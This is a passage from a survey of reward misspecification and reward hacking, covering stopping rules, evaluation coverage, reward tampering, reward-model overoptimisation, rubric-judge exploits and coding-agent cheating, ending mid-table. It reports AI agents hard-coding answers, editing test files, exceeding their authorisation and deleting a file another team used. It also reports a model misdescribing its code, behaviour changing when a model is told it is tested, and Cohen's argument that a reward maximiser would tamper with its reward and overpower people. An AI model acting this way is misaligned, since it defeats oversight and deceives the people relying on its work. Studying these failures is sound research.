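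Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop training. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between her measure and the value. At each step, she divides the gain in measured reward by the distance that the policy's visit counts move. She stops as soon as this ratio falls below sin θ times the length of the reward vector (again without the parts that no policy can affect). In the example, this threshold is 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.19. The ratio is 0.37 on the way to the edge and 0.07 along it, so she stops at the edge, where the value is highest. If she knew that the angle was below 11 degrees, the rule would let her train to the end.

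The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any value function within the angle could fall. If the measure had been exactly right, the designer would have given up the last 0.04 for nothing. In tests on small artificial environments with randomly drawn rewards, the rule prevented every fall in value but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Without the rule, value fell late in training in only 19.3 percent of runs. Stopping early therefore makes sense mainly when a fall would be very harmful. The rule also depends on θ, and a designer who underestimates the angle has no protection.

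With the original values, where a false promise was worth −1, the angle is 119 degrees. Choosing at random is worth 0.13, and training on the measure lowers this value from the first step, so no stopping point improves on random choice.

### Whether evaluation must miss most of quality

The angle would matter less if designers could usually make it small, but *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Wang and Huang, proves that they can't remove it. The paper assumes that the quality of a system's work has N dimensions, of which evaluation covers only K. The system responds to evaluation and divides a fixed budget of effort among all N dimensions, with diminishing returns on each.

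The designer puts a weight wᵢ on dimension i, and the evaluation puts a weight rᵢ on each dimension it covers. The system acts as if its own weights were

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension that the evaluation covers,
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for any other,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of its behaviour that evaluation drives. The ratio of the system's weight to the designer's is the distortion index. The paper proves that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension, and normally puts in less.

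For example, suppose a system writes reports and the evaluation covers their organisation but not the accuracy of their sources. Organisation and accuracy each have a true weight of 1, the evaluation gives organisation a weight of 1, and λ is ½. The system's weights are then 1 for organisation and ½ for accuracy. If quality on each dimension is the square root of effort and the budget is 10, the best split is 5 and 5, but the system puts 8 into organisation and 2 into accuracy. Total quality falls from 4.47 to 4.24.

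A designer can estimate the index before releasing a system by asking experts for the wᵢ and calculating how the reward model responds to each dimension. If raters reward pleasing answers more than the designer would, the index predicts flattery. But the paper wrongly claims that a measured dimension with an index below 1 gets too little effort. If the evaluation's weight on organisation falls to 0.8, its index is 0.9, and the system still puts 7.6 into it instead of 5. With a fixed budget, whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends only on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions.

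The example also shows how much the model assumes about the system. If the evaluation's weight is 100, accuracy gets almost no effort. If it is 0.1, the split is 5.5 and 4.5, and if the designer stops evaluating altogether, the split is perfect. This is because the system uses its whole effort budget even without evaluation, like Holmström and Milgrom's remodelling contractor, who would work eight hours without a bonus, and because its other motivation already agrees with the designer. A learner that gets all its motivation from reward would have nothing else to guide its effort if evaluation stopped.

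A single score for the whole result can remove the distortion, although the theorem seems to rule this out. The paper argues that a single number is one dimension of feedback however complex the grader is, so K is 1 and most of the quality is uncontrolled. But the designer's objective in the model, the weighted sum of all N dimensions, is also a single number. If the score equals this sum, the evaluation gives every dimension the same weight as the designer does, and the system splits its effort 5 and 5. This case satisfies all the paper's stated assumptions.

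The result therefore comes from a further step in the model, which gives each unmeasured dimension a reward weight of zero. The number of dimensions in a score doesn't determine its quality. As with performance pay, one measure is enough if it responds to everything in the right proportions. This is hard to achieve because a grader can see at a glance whether a report is well organised but has to look up the sources to see whether they are accurate.

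Rewarding the main goal doesn't guarantee a good balance between goals either. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a language model that gets one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer. Suppose a quick guess is always short and is right 10 percent of the time, while working the problem out gives an answer that is right 91 percent of the time and short 10 percent of the time. The guess earns 1.1 points on average and the worked answer 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that, if the two points count equally, the average course of a standard training method ends with the model always guessing, wherever it starts. If correctness makes up 90 percent of the true value and brevity the rest, the designer gets an average value of 0.19 per answer instead of 0.83.

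She could give less than a full point for brevity. In this setup, that works if the weight on brevity is below the model's chance of success when it works out a problem that has no short correct answer, which is 0.9 here. But that chance is lower for harder problems and weaker models, which may be why Li and colleagues found that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. They propose giving the point for brevity only when the answer is correct. The guess then earns 0.2 and the worked answer still earns 1.01.

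**More tools.** Wang and Huang also argue that coverage shrinks as a system gets more tools, such as a web browser or a calendar, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. They assume that T tools create at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is the fraction of pairs that interact. Suppose α is 0.2 and the designer can evaluate five dimensions per tool. Ten tools create 19 dimensions, and she can evaluate them all. A hundred tools create 1,090, of which she covers 46 percent, and a thousand create 100,900, of which she covers 5 percent. Coverage falls toward zero unless her evaluation budget grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

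The arithmetic is correct, but the paper's conclusion that hacking then gets worse without limit doesn't follow. If the assumptions of the report-writing example apply to every dimension, covering 46 percent of them loses about 5 percent of the best possible quality, and covering 5 percent loses 2 percent. An evaluation that covers few dimensions diverts little effort, and the rest goes where the designer wants it. The conclusion would hold for a system driven entirely by evaluation (λ = 1), but the paper excludes this case. Such a system would ignore everything unmeasured, and with 5 percent coverage it would reach only 22 percent of the best possible quality.

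Counting dimensions also treats them all as equally important and assumes that each interaction must be checked separately. But a test of the final result, such as whether a traveller ends up with the right ticket, checks many interactions at once. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same model more and more tools to see whether its work gets worse on dimensions that nobody evaluates, which would help settle the matter.

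They also conjecture that a capable enough system would start spending effort to make its work harder to evaluate, but they give only a partial argument for this.

### When the learner can reach the measure

The buyer of a firm gains nothing by falsifying its books, because his income is the money the firm makes. Branch managers at Wells Fargo gained from fake customer accounts, because the bank paid them according to the number of accounts opened. A learner is in the managers' position because its reward is a number that a program computes from sensors or people's ratings, and the learner may be able to influence the program, the sensors or the ratings.

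Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the system receives. The system can tamper with the program that computes the reward or with the information the program uses.

They illustrate the first kind with a simple game in which a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. If the system visits the user, he corrects the program. Standing on certain squares switches the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. A system that maximises its observed reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks, it earns 3 at each step, compared with 1 for doing what the user wants.

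A perfect measuring device wouldn't solve this problem. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, the researcher imagines a magic box that always displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the system as its reward. The system can explain all its past rewards either by the number on the box or by the number the camera sees. If it holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera, it learns that its reward depends only on what the camera sees.

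Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that no observation can refute the idea that the goal was the reward itself. In the interview, Cohen lists what the argument assumes:

- The system forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests hypotheses when a test is worth the trouble.
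- It doesn't consider the box far more likely than the camera from the start.
- Tests are cheap.
- It is able to get the better of the people who would stop it.

The last assumption matters because people would remove a sheet of paper, so the system could secure its reward only by preventing anyone from ever interfering.

The argument is more alarming when effort has no downside. A human cheat stops when further precautions aren't worth the trouble. Cohen points out that a system that only maximises reward loses nothing by spending energy, so it would keep taking precautions to reduce its chance of losing the reward from one in a million to one in ten million. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy, which could leave people with none to grow food.

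Tampering counts as a measurement gap, since the measured reward is high and the value is low. But improving the magic box can't close this gap, because the designer would also have to protect everything between the box and the learner from the learner's own actions.

Cohen himself thinks the argument fails for a system that only plays chess. The hypothesis "I get a reward when I win" is much simpler than one about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game, and moving pieces is a poor way to test which is right. The argument is about systems that act in the world and have to understand cameras and computers anyway.

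The interviewers suggested covering the camera a few times during training and telling the system that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that if the designer does this by pressing a button, the system can conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. He acknowledged that enough such complications might make the camera hypothesis too unwieldy for the system to consider, and he thought the idea was worth studying.

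Everitt and colleagues instead change the objective so that the system judges its plans by its current reward program. A future change to the program then brings it no benefit, and in the game it never sets both rewards to +1. But if it foresees that a corrected program would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its current program will always control its behaviour, it neither seeks nor avoids the correction. The user can then correct the program, and the system gathers diamonds.

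The system could also treat the user's feedback as evidence about what he wants, so that changing the feedback doesn't change the goal. It then has a reason to seek better evidence, although Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by interrogating the user. The designer must also specify how the feedback relates to what the user wants, and a mistake there could make the system ignore a genuine correction. All these designs assume, among other things, that the reward program or the feedback affects the world only through the system.

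*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, disputes the premise that training on reward produces a system that would choose reward over completing its task. If the essay is right, a system could know how to fool the camera without being inclined to do it. But if a system happened to cover the camera during training, the extra reward would still make it more likely to do so again.

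## Experiments that compare measured reward with true value

A designer who trains on a faulty measure usually has nothing better to check it against. To learn how much harm the fault does, researchers set up tasks where they know the true value but keep it out of training. They train a policy on the measure, score it on the true value, and see whether true value rises with measured reward.

### Simulated tasks with two rewards

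True value is easiest to know when the researcher defines it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote true rewards, and nine faulty versions of them, for simulators of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies on the faulty versions and made some policies more capable than others, mainly by using larger networks.

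In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp, and the policy controls some of them. The true reward favors short journey times, but the faulty version favors a high average speed. Policies with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the average journey took much longer because people were stuck on the ramp.

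Across the nine cases, true reward fell in five as the policies became more capable. In four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain network size, so a designer who extrapolated from smaller networks would have had no warning. The kind of fault seems to matter, although nine cases are few:

| Fault in the reward | Cases | Cases where true reward fell |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredients, wrong weights | 4 | 1 |
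| Different or missing ingredients | 4 | 3 |
| Right quantity, measured in too few places | 1 | 1 |

Even one of the harmless cases, a Riverraid reward with too small a penalty for jerky movement, lowered the true reward when training ran for long enough. Another Riverraid reward did no harm. It paid the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Better pilots survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned points. (Some policies found a bug that kept the plane parked at the start of the level, where it was perfectly safe.)

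In most of the nine cases the faulty and true rewards were strongly correlated, but the harm still occurred, as Baker's analysis of pay suggests. The COVID simulator also reproduced Baker's finding that a better-informed agent can be worse for the principal. When more random testing gave the policy better information about infections, its measured reward showed no clear change and its true reward tended to fall slightly.

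### A large reward model in place of people

Nobody can write down a formula for a good reply, so companies train language models on the score of a reward model, a network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of replies to predict which one they would prefer. Asking people to judge the results is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. They had the gold model choose between the replies in 100,000 pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and scored its replies with the gold model.

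They optimised either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. To compare amounts of optimisation, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's replies have moved from the original policy's. If d is the square root of this divergence, the gold score R follows these curves:

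- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly errors in the measure cancel them. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2, where it is 1 standard deviation above its starting point, and returns to its starting point at d = 4. Reaching the peak means choosing the best of about 150 replies. If a better reward model halved β, the peak would double to 2 standard deviations, but reaching it would mean choosing the best of about 24 million replies.

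Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. β fell roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and made the later fall smaller, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect.

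Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose that measured reward is true value plus independent noise, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread. A reply that scores 2 points above average on the measure is, on average, 1 point above average in true value. Choosing replies with higher scores therefore keeps raising true value, at half the rate. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to replies unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, its scores may keep rising with length after extra length stops helping. The difference between random error and this kind of error is the same as the difference between precision and congruence in pay.

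In these experiments, a penalty for moving away from the original policy, which is the designer's substitute for a low bonus, had an effect like stopping training early. At any given distance from the original policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses GPT-4's judgements of which reply is better as the measure of true value and finds that the curve found for reinforcement learning fits these methods too.

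Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply the missing formula for data. In their model, the true values of possible replies are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M replies, and the designer knows nothing about any others, so she can't do better than to pick the best of those. If only a fraction p of replies suit a given prompt, and the policy may move at most a divergence K from the original, its average gain is at most

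σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If p is 1 and K is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.8σ, and 300,000 allow up to 5.2σ. A further 1.4σ would take about a billion comparisons. The formula also implies that the distance a designer lets the policy move should grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data she has.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0 percent for a curve in log M and 57.1 percent for a straight line in M. The test therefore establishes slow growth more firmly than its exact form, although √(log M) fit significantly better than log M for the larger reward models. The pattern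 held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the comparisons.

The formula accounts for the peak in true value but not the decline after it. In the model, optimizing a reward inferred correctly from the comparisons never lowers true value. It only stops raising it once the information in the data is used up.

### Judges with a checklist

For tasks such as medical advice, designers increasingly write a rubric for each question that lists the criteria for a good answer. A language model judges which criteria a reply meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the judge's score into true reward, bias and noise, and defines hacking as growth in the bias during training.

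Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a better judge helps. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions, once with the cheap GPT-4o-mini as judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. To check the judges, they used a panel of three stronger models from different companies, none of which was used in training. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

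| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical / science | 83% / 76% | 92% / 92% |
| New credits that were wrong, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| Best score on HealthBench, a separate medical test | 0.293 at step 200, then falling | 0.316 at the last step |

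Before training, GPT-4o-mini as judge wrongly credited only about 10 percent of all medical criteria. The percentages for new credits have a different base, but the contrast still suggests that checking a judge on an untrained model's replies tells a designer little about how reliable the judge will be during training.

The stronger judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weaker one. It made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a reply that met only half of a criterion or that mentioned the right topic without making the required claim.

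Even with the stronger judge, the rubric was a faulty measure. Strong judges preferred the trained model when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the model from before training when they graded without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this is because the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, though their evidence is only correlational. A better judge makes the reward match the rubric more closely, but doesn't help with qualities that the rubric omits.

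Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the cheap judge and changed the reward instead. At each training step they ignored a random 30 or 50 percent of the criteria, so that no single trick would earn a high reward every time. Every 20 steps they tested the model on questions from a different benchmark, and both the cheap judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

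When an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on science questions with the full rubric, its score from the stronger judge peaked at 67.5 percent around step 200 and had fallen 21.5 points by step 600, while its score from the cheap judge kept rising. Ignoring half the criteria reduced the drop to 16.4 points. On medical questions the benefit was smaller, averaging about 2 points late in training. Ignoring criteria costs nothing, but it only slowed the decline.

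The stronger judge could also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift its whole curve up or down, so it couldn't make the curve fall while the weaker judge's curve rose. A bias that changed as the model changed could produce that pattern. To check for this, they looked at which criteria the weaker judge overcredited and how the answers had changed, and found the kind of formulaic answers one would expect from hacking.

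*RubricArmor* (2026) addresses the problem earlier, by repairing faults in the rubrics before training begins.

### Two good rewards that make a bad one

The measure can also fail when each of its parts is sound. Li and colleagues predicted that a model rewarded equally for correct and for short answers will end up guessing. They tested this on mathematics problems with known answers, using a model with 4 billion parameters and a bonus for answers under 200 tokens.

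| Reward in training | Problems solved within four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

They also rewarded programs for running in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in their set could do. With equal weights, the model learned to write programs that exit immediately, and it solved 10.8 percent of the problems instead of 59.3 percent. When speed counted only for correct programs, it solved 58.5 percent. This fix did not require better measurement. Random dropout did not work as a substitute. In a test with rewards for correctness, brevity and negative answers, a model trained with dropout exploited the two easy rewards and its correctness collapsed.

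### Optimisation pressure and the price of evaluation

In the language-model experiments, the gap usually grew as training against a fixed, flawed measure went on. It is less clear whether a more capable learner widens the gap. Larger networks did widen it in the simulators of Pan and colleagues. But when Gao and colleagues replaced a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the weak judge, and the share of wrong new credits rose by about 25 points for each. In the medical runs of Yang and colleagues, the gap between the two judges was 50 points for the smallest model and 40 for the largest.

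One possible reason is that a small network may be unable to find the exploit in a traffic simulator, whereas even a small language model can format an answer as a checklist.

Better measures helped, but with diminishing returns. The contract models predict diminishing returns only for measures that are already nearly right. With preference data, returns diminish from the start because each additional reply the designer learns about is less likely to beat the best one she already knows.

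How she uses an expensive measure matters as well. Yang and colleagues put the price of their stronger judge at 20 times that of the cheap one, too much for grading every reply in training. But they could afford to consult it every 20 steps, and a designer who did the same could simply stop at the peak. On the science questions she would have kept a score of 67.5 percent. The run with half the criteria ignored averaged 57.4 percent over its last 200 steps. (This slightly flatters early stopping, because it picks the best moment in hindsight.)

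Mahmoud and colleagues found an easier way to tell when to stop training. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, had it write answers, and calculated how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In every run, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end of training, so it didn't show when to stop.

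Designers can also collect fresh comparisons during training. Gao and colleagues calculate that doing this k times instead of once would raise the final gold score by β · d · log k, provided that the curve kept its shape. They didn't test this.

### Coding agents that game their tests

For commercial coding agents, researchers mostly measure how often an agent cheats, because they can't rerun the company's training. *SpecBench* (2026) gives the agent visible tests that check each feature of a program separately, then uses hidden tests to check whether the features work together. A program that passes 95 percent of the visible tests and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 35 points. Every task comes with a solution that passes both sets, so impossible tests can't cause the gap.

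*Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that an honest bug can also make a program fail hidden tests. The designer loses the same value whether the cause is a bug or cheating, but the remedy may differ. The study counts confirmed cheating only among programs that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that never passes them would look perfectly honest.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, compared ways of detecting cheating by coding agents. They gave agents programming problems in a setting where they could easily hard-code the expected answers or edit the test files, and checked the detection methods against human review. A language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. They saw explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and misaligned behaviour by Google's Gemini CLI.

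Tasks that cannot be completed honestly give a cleaner standard, since any success must be a hack. According to *Reward Hacking*, a digest of an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 45 percent of impossible coding problems and the later Claude Mythos Preview hacked 37.5 percent. An instruction not to hack cut these rates to 37.5 and 20 percent, respectively. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, a similar instruction cut Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent but raised that of Opus 4.6 from 24 to 31.6 percent. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants hacks in text games so that a program can detect each use.

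In November 2025, Anthropic also reported an experiment on how hacking develops during training. Researchers gave a model synthetic documents about possible hacks and then trained it on coding environments from the company's production training. They counted hacking as having begun once more than 2 percent of episodes contained a successful hack. The model then behaved worse on all their tests of general conduct.

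Newer models often do better in such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went beyond what its instructions authorised 48 percent of the time, and the later GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a December 2026 comparison in which the safety company Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked 0.8 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 percent. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

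These rates can't establish the effect of better evaluation, because the models differ in many other ways and the comparisons don't include what each company spent on its graders. The rates also come from tests designed to elicit cheating, so they are weak evidence of how often a model cheats in ordinary use. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic reported that one kind of unwanted action aimed at finishing a user's task appeared in fewer than 0.01 percent of the completions it monitored.

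### Hacks that nobody detects

A low measured cheating rate can mean that a model rarely cheats or that its cheating goes unnoticed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026, on LessWrong) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on a set of tasks built to tempt models into shortcuts, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. In the cases that the graders marked as cheating, the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. Its explanations seemed honest, so when peralice first skimmed these cases, they looked like grader errors.

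On one of these tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated 34 percent of the time. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, at 57 percent against 53. This is one task and a few days' work, but it suggests that the newer model behaves better when told that it is being measured.

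In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company's own reviewers judged that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36 percent. Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed the models' behaviour, so outsiders can't correct the published rates for this effect. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability.

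The gold standards have the same weakness. The panel of Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other, which still leaves many disputed cases. Gao and colleagues list as their main limitation that a gold model does not capture the gap between what people choose and what they want. They cite a robot hand that was trained on human feedback to grasp a ball and learned to make the judges think it was grasping it. A gold model trained on those judges' choices would have scored the trick as a success, so comparing the measured reward with the gold model's score would have shown no gap.

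## When the true value is not the best reward to train on

Suppose the designer has no measurement problem, because she can calculate the true value of whatever the system does and the system can't interfere with the calculation. If training always found the policy with the highest expected return, no reward would work better than the true value. The theorem about selling the firm similarly assumes that the agent chooses his own best action. But a learner may run out of time, forget what it has seen or look only a few steps ahead. The designer may then get more true value by training it on a different reward.

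### Choosing a reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, took evolution as their model. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but it has probably also made them enjoy exploring and playing, because these activities helped their ancestors reproduce. The rewards that guide an animal are therefore separate from the measure of its design's success.

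A designer can separate them too. Let F(h) be her score for h, everything that happens in a learner's lifetime, and let 𝓡 be the set of rewards she is willing to consider. The optimal reward is

R* = the R in 𝓡 that maximises E[F(h) | the learner trains on R].

In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) assumes that the designer understands her own preferences, which leaves out the measurement gap. If the set 𝓡 of candidate rewards includes the true value, the optimal reward does at least as well by definition. Experiments can show when it does better.

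In one experiment by Singh and his co-authors, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Its score rose by 1 for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking added nothing to the score, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty. Of the 3,240 rewards the researchers tried, many beat every reward that depended only on hunger, and all of these better rewards penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, and performance fell off quickly on either side of it. Some rewards made drinking so attractive that the animal didn't eat often enough. The penalty helped because the animal's life was short. Given unlimited time, the learning algorithm would have learned without it that water makes eating possible.

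In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) studied learners with other limits. In their experiments, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors on a grid of nine squares. When it eats a worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants it to eat as many worms as possible, so the true value is 1 per worm.

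In one version, the bird can see a worm only when it is on the same square. It plans far ahead, but its model of the world only counts how often each move from each square has led to each result. It doesn't keep track of which corridors it has just checked. The researchers searched for a better reward of the form

β₁ · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ · (1 − 1/c),

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0 if it repeats the action at once and 0.9 if it waits ten steps. The best weights they found were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for doing something it hadn't done recently.

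| Bird | Worms per 1,000 steps | Steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true value | 0.0086 | about 116,000 |
| Moves at random | 6.0 | 167 |
| Trained on the redesigned reward | 74.5 | 13 |
| Remembers where it has looked, trained on the true value | 115.3 | 9 |

The bird trained on exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than one that moved at random. Its model treated each visit to a corridor as a fresh chance of finding a worm, but the worm doesn't move until the bird eats it, which probably explains why the bird got stuck. The redesigned reward kept the bird searching, and it ate 65 percent as many worms as a bird with a proper memory.

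In another version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of moves ahead. Eight moves are enough to reach a worm from any square, and no reward did better than the true value for a bird that could plan that far. With most shorter limits, a redesigned reward helped, sometimes as much as letting the bird plan two more moves ahead.

The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In an experiment that Sorg reports, a learner can eat worms, which are easy to find and worth 0.04 each. It can also carry a worm around some barriers to a pond and use it to catch a fish worth 1. Adding a constant to every reward can change how this kind of learner explores, so Sorg compared many constants and kept the best. Even with that constant, a learner trained on the true value took up fishing only if its life lasted at least about 40,000 steps. With the best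 reward, it took up fishing if its life lasted at least 26,000 steps.

A learner that lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps had time to learn to fish but not to benefit from it. In that case, the best reward function rewarded eating worms and heavily punished eating fish. For longer lives, the best one punished eating worms, so that the learner wouldn't eat its bait on the way to the pond. A reward that ranks worms above fish has a very large measurement gap, yet training on it gave the designer more of what she wanted than training on her true value did.

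### Waiting for the first success

The simplest exact reward is 1 for completing a task and 0 for failing. A learner can learn from this reward only if it sometimes succeeds. Suppose a task requires a series of correct choices, each between two options, and the learner starts by choosing at random.

| Correct choices in a row | Average tries until the first success | Chance of any success in 12,000 tries |
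|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | almost 100% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 95% |
| 16 | 65,536 | 17% |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1% |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.001% |

Every reward before the first success is zero, however large the designer makes the prize. A person who hears of a prize for opening a safe has a reason to look for the combination, but the prize can't affect the training of a policy of this kind until the policy happens to open the safe. Until then, as *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy may settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing.

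Finding the reward once may not be enough for an agent to learn the task, either. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports results on DeepSea, a test of exploration in which greater depth means a longer path to the reward. A2C, a standard algorithm, was trained for 12,000 episodes per run. At a depth of 12, it found the reward in all 15 runs and succeeded in 89 percent of episodes at the end of training. At a depth of 14, it found the reward in 12 of the 15 runs, but its success rate at the end of training was zero.

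Language models don't start from random choices, but they can have the same problem. A common training method gives the model the same task n times, and makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, the model learns nothing from that task. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, calculate the chance of a mixed group. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it is

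1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With a success rate of 5 percent, a group of 8 attempts contains both successes and failures 34 percent of the time, and a group of 32 does 81 percent of the time. With a success rate of 0.1 percent, the designer would need about 1,600 attempts to get both in a group 80 percent of the time.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark. Only about 5 percent of its attempts passed any test, so in nearly every group of attempts, all of them failed. Training was stable, but the model didn't learn to fix any new bugs. Each attempt involved around ten commands, and a single reward at the end couldn't show which of them had mattered.

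Designers often respond by giving partial credit. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that rewarding only success was enough to train video models on mazes, which they could often solve from the start. On the puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, which they almost never solved at first, that reward gave them little to learn from, and partial credit helped. Designers also commonly add a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. But extra rewards can mislead, as they did with the circling cyclist, and Lidayan, Dennis and Russell mention learners that become fixated on noisy television screens. A designer who starts with a perfect measure may therefore introduce a measurement gap on purpose.

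### A language model held near its starting point

The learner in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, by Wang, Lin and co-authors, has a different limit, the usual penalty for moving away from the language model that training started with, the base model. The new policy maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the base model. The solution gives each reply a probability proportional to

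(its probability under the base model) × e^(reward/β).

In the paper's example, the base model gives a left-leaning reply to a political question with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1. The user values the left-leaning reply at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1.

| Rewards for the two replies | Weight of left-leaning reply | Weight of neutral reply | Probability of neutral reply | Average value to the user |
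|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (the true values) | 0.9 · e¹ = 2.45 | 0.1 · e² = 0.74 | 23% | 1.23 |
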